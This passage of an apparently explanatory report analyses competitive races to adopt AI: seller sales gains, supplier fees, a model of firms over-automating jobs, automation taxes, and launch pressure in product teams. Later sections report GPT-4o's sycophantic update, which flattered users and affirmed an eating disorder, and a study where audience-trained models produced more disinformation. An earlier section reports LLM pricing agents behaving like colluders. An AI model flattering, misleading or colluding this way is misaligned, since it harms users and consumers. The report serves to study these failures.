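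The largest measured gains come from a setting where every rival was offered the same tool. In 2024 a leading Chinese e-commerce platform built generative AI into the software its sellers use to run their shops, free for a month and then for 99 yuan (about $14) a month. *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares sellers that adopted the tool with similar sellers that did not, all with annual sales below 5 million yuan. Adoption raised monthly sales by 51.6%, mainly through more orders, and the smallest sellers had the largest percentage gains.

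Barwick and colleagues conclude that AI expanded the market instead of merely moving sales from non-adopters to adopters. In product categories where buyers and sellers had lacked good information about each other, they found that existing sellers' sales rose and more new sellers and products appeared. Some of the extra business may still have come from shops outside the platform. The results also cover only sales, and a seller that spends more on stock or discounts can sell 50% more without making more profit.

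AI's effects on whole economies are still faint. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, an analysis mostly completed in June 2026, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judged that AI had added little to American productivity growth and that the recent improvement probably had older causes. In *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, Colajanni (2026) found higher labour productivity where more firms used AI, although productive firms may also be quicker to adopt it.

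Together, the studies show that many adopters have gained something but few have gained much. They don't show whether most firms are poorer than they would have been if none had adopted, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Comparing adopters with non-adopters can't show this either. In the example, a lone adopter earns 533 more than its rival, but when both adopt, each earns less than it did before either adopted.

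### Whether savings reach customers

The two firms in the example pass on part of their saving because they compete. If both had the tool but set their output together, as a single monopolist would, the price would be 60 again and customers would gain nothing. Each firm would earn 400 after the fee, the same as before AI.

AI might weaken competition if firms let it set their prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) simulated markets in which language models set prices, and scored the result for consumers from 0 (the monopoly outcome) to 1 (ordinary competition). A market that mixed all the models scored 0.94. But in markets run only by Gemini or only by Claude, the models moved money from consumers to firms, as collusion does. Rivals that all buy the same pricing tool may therefore compete less than rivals that buy different ones, even if their managers never speak to each other. Real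 markets have more varied products and customers than a simulation, and people can overrule the software.

AI may also bring in new competitors. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025) argues that AI can let small teams do work that once needed a large skilled staff, which makes it cheaper to enter a market. When firms use AI to build software they would otherwise have bought, they gain and software sellers lose sales. In a McKinsey survey by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026), *The state of AI in 2026*, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools.

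Cheaper competitors can cause some prices to rise. Suppose a prestigious law firm spends 100 on an hour's work and has 100 clients who would pay at most 300 for an hour and 60 who would pay 500. It makes a profit of 32,000 by charging everyone 300, and would make only 24,000 by charging 500. Then AI makes cheaper firms good enough for 70 of the clients who would pay at most 300, and they leave. Charging 300 would now make only 18,000, so the firm raises its price to 500 and makes 24,000.

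Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026) model this effect more fully in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*. They report that revenue at the largest American law firms grew by 13% in 2025 while billable hours hardly changed. All three work for a company that publishes tests of legal AI, and they acknowledge that clients began moving work to cheaper firms long before generative AI, so the figures are consistent with the argument but don't prove it. Some people now do without a lawyer. The share of federal civil cases with a self-represented party, excluding prisoners' cases, reached 16.8% in fiscal 2025, after staying between 9.5% and 12.1% for nearly two decades.

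### When the AI supplier takes a share

In the example, the two firms pay 800 in fees. If the tool costs little to provide, most of this is profit for the supplier, who may have gained more from the race than anyone else.

A supplier with no competitors could charge more than 400. If a firm's rival has the tool, the firm earns 178 without it and 711 minus the fee with it, so it will pay up to 533. At that fee both firms still buy, and each is left with 178, less than half of what it earned before AI. If the two firms had to accept or refuse the tool together, they would pay no more than 311 each. The supplier can charge each firm another 222 because a firm that refuses alone would face a rival that has the tool.

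Customers still gain 622 in this case, because a fixed fee doesn't change the cost of making one more unit. A usage fee would raise that cost. If the supplier charged just under 20 for each unit made with the tool, firms would be barely willing to adopt it. The price would stay close to 60, the supplier would collect nearly 800, and customers would gain almost nothing.

Economists Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton examine both kinds of fee in a model of a whole economy. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, assume that a foreign monopolist supplies the AI, so the fees leave the country. New firms enter the adopting industry until entry no longer pays. A fixed access fee therefore harms customers too, because it leaves room for fewer firms and so for less variety. The change in the country's real income is the product of three ratios:

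(old unit cost ÷ new unit cost)^α × (F ÷ (F + φ))^(α/(σ − 1)) × (new income ÷ old income)

α is the share of spending that goes to the adopting industry, φ is the access fee, F is a firm's other fixed cost, and σ measures how readily customers switch between products. Suppose α is 0.5, σ is 3, and AI cuts the unit cost, including the usage fee, by 20%. With no access fee and no change in income, people are 11.8% better off. If the access fee is a quarter of F and income falls by 5%, they are only 0.5% better off.

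When firms adopt AI, the workers they displace crowd into other industries and push down wages there. In this model, firms either automate the work or they don't, so a moderate rise in the price of AI doesn't make human labour competitive again or bring jobs back. It does make the industry's products more expensive for everyone, usually including the displaced workers, so some workers can lose through both lower wages and higher prices.

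Athey and Scott Morton also warn that a limit on one fee shifts the charge to the other. In the two-firm example, suppose a regulator caps the fixed fee at 400 when the supplier would have charged 533. The supplier's best response is to add a usage fee of 5 per unit, which raises the price customers pay from 46.7 to 50 and shrinks their gain from 622 to 450. Each firm is 47 better off, while the supplier loses only 17 of its 1,067. A regulator would therefore have to limit both fees, though they note that limits that are too strict could weaken the incentive to develop better AI.

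The model shows what a powerful supplier could do, but it does not include an estimate of how much power today's developers have. Its assumption that profits leave the country fits most countries better than the United States, where the largest Western developers are based. The evidence on prices is mixed. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that the price of a token, the unit of text used to measure and bill AI use, fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. A standard index of market concentration, which is 10,000 for a monopoly, fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, equivalent to going from about two equal firms to about five. But the prices of the most capable models showed no such steady decline.

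*State of AI* (2026) finds that on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many developers' models, a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. It concludes that developers of closed models can still charge high prices for critical work. But the finding compares models of different quality, so it probably understates how many customers would leave if one developer raised its price.

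The way companies compete also affects what their AI supplier earns. In the model from *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), an AI developer always gains when its customers compete harder on quality, but it can lose when they compete harder on price, partly because they spend less on adapting its AI to their own data.

### When the race is good for others

A race among adopters can benefit people outside it only if AI makes something cheaper or better. When rivals use AI only to win each other's customers, as with the insurers' advertisements, it produces little benefit to offset the cost. When AI does save money, customers receive more of the saving if the firms keep competing after they adopt it and can switch AI suppliers when theirs raises its price. Customers also need to be able to judge what they are buying, or they may pay less for a worse product without realizing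 it.

Even then, customers may gain at the expense of displaced workers, whose loss depends mostly on how soon they find comparable jobs. The small sellers on the Chinese platform come close to the favourable case, since they have many rivals and pay little for the tool. A race between two insurers to automate claims looks much less promising, because policyholders may not discover that a system is faulty until it rejects their claims.

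## Why competing firms may cut more jobs than is good for them

In the two-firm output example, customers had as much money to spend after both firms adopted the cost-cutting tool as they had before. But workers are also customers, and they spend less when they lose their wages. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry in which this lost spending reduces firms' sales. It concludes that competing firms will replace more workers with AI than is good for the firms themselves, even if every manager foresees the fall in sales.

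### How one firm's layoffs cost its rivals sales

Suppose an industry has N identical firms. Each has the same number of tasks, and one worker does each task for a wage w. AI can do a task at a cost c, so automating it saves s = w − c. A firm automates its easiest tasks first. Once it has automated a share a of them, fitting AI to the next one costs k × a, where k measures how hard integration is. (These letters are unrelated to those in earlier formulas.)

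A displaced worker recovers a share η of the old wage, from a new job or from benefits, and loses the rest. Workers spend a share λ of their income on the industry's products. Each automated task therefore reduces the industry's sales by

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

The firms split the industry's sales equally, so the firm that automates the task loses only ℓ/N and its rivals lose the rest. One more automated task adds s − ℓ/N − k × a to the firm's profit. The firm keeps automating until this reaches zero, at

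a = (s − ℓ/N)/k

If the firms chose a single rate together, they would count the whole loss ℓ and stop at

a = (s − ℓ)/k

The gap between the two rates is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, as long as both lie between 0 and 1. A firm's own best rate doesn't depend on its rivals' rates, so it is a dominant strategy.

In *Marx, Keynes, and A.I*, the writer John Ganz (2026) compares the model to Karl Marx's "coercive competition", in which rivalry forces each firm to do what makes sense for it, even though this undermines the conditions that all firms depend on.

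### What the race costs ten firms

This example uses a wage of 1, an AI cost of 0.3, λ = 0.5, η = 0.3 and k = 1, which are illustrative values, not estimates from data. Automating a task saves 0.7 and reduces the industry's sales by 0.35. The table shows the results for different numbers of firms. The profit gain is an average over all of a firm's tasks, and workers' income includes what displaced workers recover.

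| Firms in the industry | Tasks automated | Profit gain per task | Workers' income, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 35% | 0.061 | 76% |
| **2** | 52.5% | 0.046 | 63% |
| **10** | 66.5% | 0.012 | 53% |
| **Very many** | 70% | 0 | 51% |

A monopolist bears all of the lost spending, so it automates 35% of its tasks, the rate that is also best for competing firms as a group. Ten competing firms each automate 66.5% of their tasks, and their gain falls from 0.061 to 0.012. With very many firms, competition eliminates the gain.

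If the ten firms agree on 35% and one secretly goes to 66.5%, its gain rises from 0.061 to 0.111, while each other firm's gain falls to 0.050. If instead nine firms go to 66.5% and one keeps to 35%, that one ends up 0.038 poorer than before AI arrived.

The ten racing firms are still slightly richer than before AI, though they earn less than they could have by holding back together. But a small increase in the cost of AI, from 0.3 to 0.4 per task, would leave each firm 0.018 per task worse off than before AI.

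The clearest case is when integration costs nothing and automating a task saves less than the spending lost as a result. With k = 0 and an AI cost of 0.8, a firm gains 0.165 on each task it automates, after counting its own share of the lost sales. All ten firms therefore automate everything, and each loses 0.15 per task. Competition to automate therefore harms firms most when AI is only a little cheaper than the workers it replaces.

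### More competitors and better AI

Each additional competitor reduces the share of the lost spending that a firm bears, so the gap grows with the number of firms. New firms don't solve the problem, because they spread the loss even more widely.

AI can improve in two ways, and only one of them widens the gap between how much firms automate and how much would be best for them jointly. A fall in the cost of AI does not widen it. If the cost falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the ten firms automate 86.5% of their tasks and the jointly best rate rises to 55%, so the gap is still 31.5 percentage points. Workers lose more jobs, but each firm's gain rises to 0.102.

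When AI produces more per task, a firm that automates more than its rivals has more to sell and wins a larger share of customers' spending. Its rivals have the same incentive, and when every firm automates more, no firm's share changes. Total spending depends on people's incomes, so the extra output only lowers the price. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place.

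Suppose people outside the industry spend 0.6 on it for every task, however much it automates. Workers spend another 0.5, so revenue starts at 1.1 per task. If AI then produces 10% more per task than a worker, the ten firms automate 73.6% of their tasks, the rate that is best for them jointly stays at 35%, and each firm ends up 0.013 poorer than before AI. However, customers get more for their money, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that their measure of welfare understates this gain. Their result therefore doesn't show that more productive AI makes people poorer overall.

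### Six policies

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test whether six policies would close the gap. Applied to the ten firms, their formulas give these rates:

| Policy | Tasks each firm automates | Jointly best rate |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 66.5% | 35% |
| **Universal basic income** | 66.5% | 35% |
| **Tax on profits** | 66.5% | 35% |
| **Retraining that raises η to 0.6** | 68% | 50% |
| **Giving workers all the profits** | 63.6% | 35% |
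| **Agreement among five of the ten firms** | 52.5% (members), 66.5% (others) | 35% |
| **Tax of 0.315 per automated task** | 35% | 35% |

A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount, whether or not they have a job. It raises the industry's sales, but by the same amount however much a firm automates. A tax on profits takes the same percentage at every level of automation, so the level that earns a firm the most before tax still earns it the most after tax.

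Scott Santens, who campaigns for a basic income, objects in a guest article for Forward Future that the result on basic income is built into the assumption. He argues that a basic income would let people retrain, wait for a good job or start a business, all of which could raise η. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also warn against reading their result as a verdict on every design of basic income. Santens is right that the assumption determines the result, but a basic income could raise or lower η. Someone who waits for a better job goes without a wage in the meantime, which lowers η at first. Santens also cites a study of Alaska's yearly dividend that found no effect on overall employment, but this is little evidence of how quickly displaced workers recover their income.

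Retraining acts directly on η, the share of their wages that displaced workers recover. If that share rises from 30% to 60%, each automated task costs the industry 0.20 in sales instead of 0.35, and the gap shrinks from 31.5 points to 18. Firms automate slightly more, but the amount of automation in their joint interest rises by more. If workers recovered their full wages, the gap would disappear. If they moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little, because each would receive only a tenth of the extra spending it created.

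Profit-sharing returns some of the lost spending, but even giving workers all profits would lower the rate only to 63.6%. Firms also wouldn't share profits voluntarily, because a firm gets back only λ/N, or 0.05, in sales for each extra unit of profit it shares.

The benefit of an agreement among firms is limited by how many join. If five of the ten firms agree to restrain themselves, each member gains 0.021 and each outsider gains 0.036. All ten do better than in the race, where each gains 0.012, but every firm would prefer that the others restrain themselves. Bargaining between a firm and its own workers can reduce layoffs, for example through severance pay, but rival firms, which have no part in the bargain, bear most of the lost sales.

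An automation tax makes the firm pay for the loss it causes others. The right charge per automated task is ℓ(1 − 1/N), which is 0.35 × 0.9 = 0.315. This reduces the firm's saving per task from 0.7 to 0.385. Subtracting the 0.035 it loses in its own sales leaves 0.35, so the firm stops automating when integration costs reach 0.35, at the jointly best rate of 35%. Even a tax half that size would recover three quarters of the profit that firms lose by automating too much.

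Who benefits from the tax depends on where the revenue goes. The tax raises 0.110 per task. If the government returns this to the firms in equal payments, each firm gains 0.061. If none of it comes back to the firms, even as sales, each ends up 0.049 poorer than before AI, which is worse than in the untaxed race. If it goes to workers who spend half of it in the industry, each firm gains about 0.006, roughly half of its gain in the race, and workers' total income is 87% of its original level instead of 53%. So the tax can make both firms and workers better off than in the untaxed race, but only if firms receive some of the revenue.

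Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas prefer to spend the revenue from an automation tax on wage insurance or retraining for displaced workers. As this spending raised η, the tax could fall. If AI became so cheap that even firms acting together would automate everything, there would be no excess automation for the tax to correct. In that case they recommend a basic income funded by a tax on profits.

To tax automation, the government would need to know how many tasks each firm had automated. It can demand payroll and purchasing records, which rivals can't, but these records don't clearly show whether software replaced a worker or helped one. A tax in one country could also push the work abroad.

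### Whether the assumptions hold

Real firms differ in size. A firm with half of an industry's sales would bear half of the lost spending and automate 52.5% of its tasks, while one with a twentieth of the sales would automate about 68%. Both would still face pressure to over-automate, but the correct tax would be 0.175 for the large firm and about 0.333 for the small one, so no single rate would be right for both.

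The value of λ matters more. Few people spend half their income on the products of the industry that employs them. If λ were 0.05, the gap for the ten firms would be only about 3 points, because nearly all the lost spending would have gone to other industries. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a single-industry model therefore understates the total harm. This is plausible, but if λ is that low, the firms in an industry would gain little from restraining one another, and the case for a tax would rest on losses across the whole economy.

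The baseline also assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the industry. Relaxing this assumption changes little, because each of the ten firms would still share the benefit of the owners' spending with the nine others. If owners spent half of their profits in the industry, the firms would automate 63.6% of their tasks instead of 66.5%.

The result depends on slow re-employment. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas rely on older research that found large and lasting earnings losses among displaced workers. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 11 million US workers in declining occupations may need new jobs, with a range of 6 to 16 million, and that only about one in seven could move into growing work with little or no retraining. But it also says the economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, and that the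 growing jobs could pay more on average. η could therefore be low for several years and then rise, which would justify a temporary tax at most.

In the model, firms all choose once, at the same time. Real firms can watch one another and slow down if others do, which sometimes sustains restraint when there are few of them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt this would work here, because firms can't easily see how much their rivals have automated and can't cheaply undo their own investments. Wages can also fall over time. If the wage fell to 0.8, AI would save less per task and the gap would shrink from 31.5 points to about 25. The gap closes completely only as wages approach the cost of AI, which would leave the remaining workers badly paid.

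### Why a fall in prices doesn't remove the loss

In the two-firm output example, customers gained more than the firms lost, because cheaper production lowered the price. In the baseline model of *The AI Layoff Trap*, by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, output is fixed and the price falls because customers have less money. That difference is partly why the paper finds a loss.

If outside customers spend 0.6 per task, the price starts at 1.1. It falls to 0.98 if the ten firms automate at the jointly best rate, and to 0.87 if they race. Workers buy less than before because their income has fallen further than the price. But outside customers get about 13% more for their money if the firms race than if they automate at the jointly best rate. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas don't count this gain in their result, which adds up profits and wages.

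Counting goods instead of money avoids this problem, but the result then depends on what displaced workers do next. Suppose the 0.3 each worker recovers is pay for producing 0.3 worth of something else. AI uses 0.3 of other resources to do the old task, so society gains nothing from the switch and loses the resources spent on integration. The race then wastes 0.221 per task, compared with 0.061 under restraint. If displaced workers each produced 0.9 elsewhere, automating up to 60% of tasks would be worthwhile. The two-firm output example depends on re-employment in the same way.

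### When the rest of the economy makes up the lost spending

Part of the money that displaced workers lose goes to owners, who save more of it than the workers would have. In an economy without frictions, these extra savings push interest rates down until other people borrow, invest and spend enough to restore total demand. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that a corrective tax would not be justified in that case. But they argue that total demand does fall when interest rates are too close to zero to drop far enough, or when displaced workers can't borrow against their future earnings.

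*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) models a whole economy in which firms also ignore how they reduce demand for one another's products. If the government and central bank do nothing, automation can cause a slump, with high productivity and high unemployment. If the central bank keeps the economy at full employment, the same technology causes a boom, and workers eventually consume more than before even though they receive a smaller share of total income.

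The central bank faces two obstacles to keeping everyone employed. Early on, wages must fall relative to prices, and since employers rarely cut wages, prices have to rise. Later, weak spending by workers may require interest rates below zero. Fornaro and Wolf therefore recommend adding employment subsidies or cuts in taxes on labour. For the ten firms, a subsidy of 0.315 for each task that a person still does would discourage automation as much as the tax does, but would cost the government money instead of raising it. Fornaro and Wolf do not predict a slump or consider it the most likely outcome.

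### What happened at Block

Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, announced on 26 February 2026 that it would cut more than 4,000 of its 10,000-plus jobs. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, told shareholders that AI tools had changed how to build and run a company. Block's shares rose more than 20% before the market opened the next day (Kurtenbach, 2026). Dorsey also predicted that most companies would make similar cuts within a year (Angelo, 2026, *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff*).

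Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give Block as an example of firms heading towards the trap. The rise in Block's share price fits their claim that a firm gains from its own job cuts, since investors evidently expected Block to keep much of the saving. It doesn't show that the cuts reduced other firms' sales, and 4,000 people are too few to have a visible effect on national spending.

AI may not fully explain Block's cuts. The company had been restructuring since 2024 while its shares lagged, according to Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026). Less than three weeks before the announcement, *Dorsey’s Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026) described a smaller round of cuts. Dorsey has said that Block hired too many people during the pandemic but corrected this in mid-2024, according to DL News' *Jack Dorsey’s Block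 slashes 40% of staff in major AI-driven restructuring*.

Some evidence also supports Dorsey. In his letter, he called 2025 "a strong year", according to American Banker's *Block's AI-driven staff purge comes with a warning*, so Block did not blame poor sales. Its finance chief told Fortune (2026) that the cuts weren't "about bloat". Gross profit per employee was about $1 million in 2025, and Block's targets imply about $2 million for 2026. Cutting 40% of the staff would by itself raise the figure only to about $1.7 million, so Block expected gross profit to grow with far fewer people. Outsiders can't tell how much of the work AI took over.

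Other companies have not followed on the scale Dorsey predicted. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) compares two McKinsey surveys. About a year ago, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within twelve months, but in this year's survey only 14% said it had. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a count for 2025 in which employers named AI as a reason for about 55,000 of more than a million announced US job cuts.

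Even these counts mix jobs replaced by AI with jobs cut for other reasons. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, notes that some companies seem to cut staff to free up cash for AI investment or to undo pandemic hiring. When Amazon laid off 16,000 people in January 2026, its finance chief linked the layoffs to reducing costs while AI spending was rising. A worker laid off to free up money for AI loses the same wage as one replaced by AI, but a tax on automated tasks would not cover the first worker's job.

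### Jobs that companies never filled

AI may reduce employment mainly by slowing hiring, as it did at the smaller Danish firms. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* with the group RAISE US. The report found, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if pre-pandemic growth had continued, a shortfall of about 4.5%. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the shortfall to reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

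The shortfall depends on the assumption that the trend from 2005 to 2019 would have continued. The researchers also name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. Evidence on entry-level jobs points more directly to AI. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but it hardly changed across the economy as a whole.

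Other evidence also suggests that young people are the most affected. Fortune (2026) reports that the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, found that the labour market was largely stable in April. But Stanford researchers found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other workers since ChatGPT's release. They also found more entry-level jobs where AI assists workers instead of replacing them.

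SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in which about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 6% had found a job that did not exist before AI, and 9% credited AI with a promotion. The survey can't count jobs that companies never advertised, and people may not know why they lost a job or failed to get one.

Unfilled jobs fit the model imperfectly. If a company doesn't replace someone who retires, its payroll shrinks as it would after a layoff. But the graduate who would have taken the job never received that wage, so spending grows more slowly instead of falling. If the graduate soon finds similar work elsewhere, η is close to 1 and little spending is lost.

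### Whether the lost spending is visible

No data yet show the lost-demand effect itself. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that in early 2026 business investment contributed more than consumer spending to American growth, and that in March households saved only 3.6% of their income, the lowest share since late 2022. They consider both consistent with the strain they predict. But heavy investment could outweigh consumer spending's contribution to growth without any loss of wages, and a low savings rate means households were spending more of their income.

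Some evidence counts against this effect. The main white-collar sectors had lost jobs since late 2022 but kept expanding their output, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026). If weak demand had caused the job losses, output should have suffered too. The effect could still have occurred in other sectors, since former office workers may have cut their spending in shops and restaurants. ProMarket reports that the sectors most exposed to AI are 11 percentage points more productive than before 2022, but that displacement "has barely begun". Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also say that displacement has not reached the scale and speed at which the effect would show, and they describe it as a vulnerability rather than a present crisis.

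They propose looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs, particularly in customer support, software services and the back offices of banks. That test can't distinguish their explanation from ordinary competition, because profits also fell in the two-firm output example, where customers had lost no income. Falling industry revenue would be somewhat better evidence, but revenue also falls when a product gets cheaper and customers buy little more of it.

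A more direct test would compare local businesses in places where many people lost office jobs to AI with those in similar places where few did. If about 3% of workers have lost a job to AI, and some have already found another, the difference would be hard to detect for now.

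## How product teams under pressure cause harm nobody intends

The models so far treat each firm as a single decision-maker that either holds back or rushes. In a real firm, executives set a launch date, a product team of engineers, designers and managers builds the product, and reviewers test it. They can all do what their jobs require, and the firm can still release a product that harms people.

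### From a rival's launch to a team's deadline

Suppose the insurer that skips testing on the system that decides claims had planned ten weeks of work, seven to build the system and three to test it. A rival then announces a similar system, and the executives bring the launch forward by two weeks. Building still takes seven weeks, which leaves one for testing. The executives have cut the schedule by a fifth but the testing time by two thirds, and if building overruns by a week there will be no testing at all. Testing loses the most time because it comes last, even though the executives may never have discussed it.

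The reviewers could ask for the two weeks back. Suppose the delay would cost the insurer 300,000 in lost sales, and there is a 10% chance of a serious fault that the extra tests would catch. Such a fault would cost policyholders 4 million and the insurer 1 million. Waiting would prevent an expected loss of 500,000, which is more than the delay costs. But only 100,000 of that loss is the insurer's own, so it can expect to earn more by launching without the delay.

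If courts made the insurer pay for all the harm, the insurer would do better to wait, but the manager in charge might still prefer to launch. Suppose the manager gets a bonus of 20,000 for meeting this quarter's growth target and would lose 50,000 in future pay if a fault came to light. With a 10% chance of a fault, launching earns the manager the bonus at an expected cost of 5,000. The insurer can correct this itself by paying the bonus later or letting reviewers stop a launch, but it has much less reason to prevent a loss that only policyholders bear.

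Experience can also make a team more willing to skip tests. Sales figures arrive within days, while a fault may take a year to appear, and even then nobody may trace it to the missing tests. Even if every fault appeared immediately, a team that launched five times without the tests would have a 59% chance of seeing no faults. It could easily conclude that the tests had been a waste of time.

A rival's launch can change the standard that a product has to meet. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on the most dangerous AI capabilities, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, executives accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the executives' decisions. The 2025 version also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, once OpenAI has confirmed that the risks have changed. This makes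 some sense, because one developer's caution prevents less harm when a rival already offers the same capability. But the rule also gives a team another argument for releasing its product.

### Google's answer to ChatGPT

Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that outside testers would try Bard first and that the public would get it within weeks. The next day, Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology.

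In Google's own promotional example, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, which astronomers had taken with another telescope in 2004. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value on 8 February.

Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March. In April, Bloomberg published an investigation based on internal documents and interviews with current and former employees. One employee had called Bard "a pathological liar", and another had described it as "worse than useless" and asked Google not to launch it. According to Bloomberg, the head of Google's AI governance team had overruled a risk evaluation by her staff that found Bard wasn't ready. She replied that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited,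 experimental launch.

Given the timing and the "code red" at Google, the company was almost certainly responding to ChatGPT. The evidence that it ignored good advice is weaker, because some employees of a company that large will oppose almost any launch, and the ones who talk to journalists are probably the most unhappy. ChatGPT also gave wrong answers, so Bard's mistakes may have added little to the number of false statements people read.

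Google itself suffered much of the harm from its hurry, because the mistake was public and anyone could check it. A firm that expects to be hurt this way has a reason to hold back if its rival does, as in the coordination game. It doesn't have the same reason when a fault pleases customers at first.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. It turned out to be sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. On 2 May it published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which described what had gone wrong.

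OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding responses that score well on signals such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour responses that agree with them.

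Before the launch, the automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they didn't explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, though staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's published guidelines for its models discourage it. OpenAI had to weigh these favourable results against a few testers' impressions. It chose to launch, and later described this as "the wrong call".

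In its first statement on the update, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Users rate a response moments after reading it, when flattery is pleasant and they haven't yet felt its consequences. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a Bloomberg example in which a tester pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and it supplied them. A person who really had the disorder might have given that response a thumbs-up.

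Small trials also miss rare harms. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If one user in 10,000 were vulnerable enough to be hurt by sycophantic replies, a trial with 10,000 users would include about one such person, while the full release would reach 50,000.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, compared the longer account to a good postmortem, the report engineers write after a service fails. The account is unusually frank, since OpenAI could have left out the testers' doubts. But the company wrote it under public criticism, and it mentions neither a rival nor a deadline. The case is good evidence that favorable numbers can outweigh a vague warning, but it doesn't establish that competition caused the decision. Still, a company that fears losing users to rivals has more reason to trust a measure of what users like.

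### Training models on what an audience prefers

Users' ratings were only one of many signals used to train GPT-4o. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when a model learns mainly from an audience's choices. The title refers to Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), about competition that makes everyone sacrifice something they value.

El and Zou used two small models that anyone can download, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article. Each task had 1,024 items. For each item, a model wrote competing versions, and 20 simulated people chose between them. GPT-4o mini simulated these people from short biographies,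 some of which described film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

El and Zou then trained each model in two ways. The simpler method trained the model to imitate the version that most of the audience had preferred. The other, which they call text feedback, also trained it to predict what each simulated person thought of the two versions. They compared the trained and untrained models on 1,024 new items per task and used GPT-4o to look for misleading or harmful content. People who checked 100 of GPT-4o's labels agreed with 88 of them.

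The table gives the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged before and after training with text feedback.

| Content flagged | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Misrepresentation in sales pitches** | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| **Populist language in campaign statements** | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| **Disinformation in campaign statements** | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
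| **Disinformation in social media posts** | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| **Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts** | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

Across both training methods, the flagged share rose in 18 of 20 comparisons. Both exceptions were for disinformation in Llama's social media posts, where the share fell from 7.78% to 6.64% with the simpler method and to 5.53% with text feedback. The posts still became more popular with the simulated audience in both cases.

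"Disinformation" here means only figures that GPT-4o flagged as absent from the source material, which would include true figures from elsewhere but exclude lies without numbers. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post gave 80.

#### What the sales figures mean

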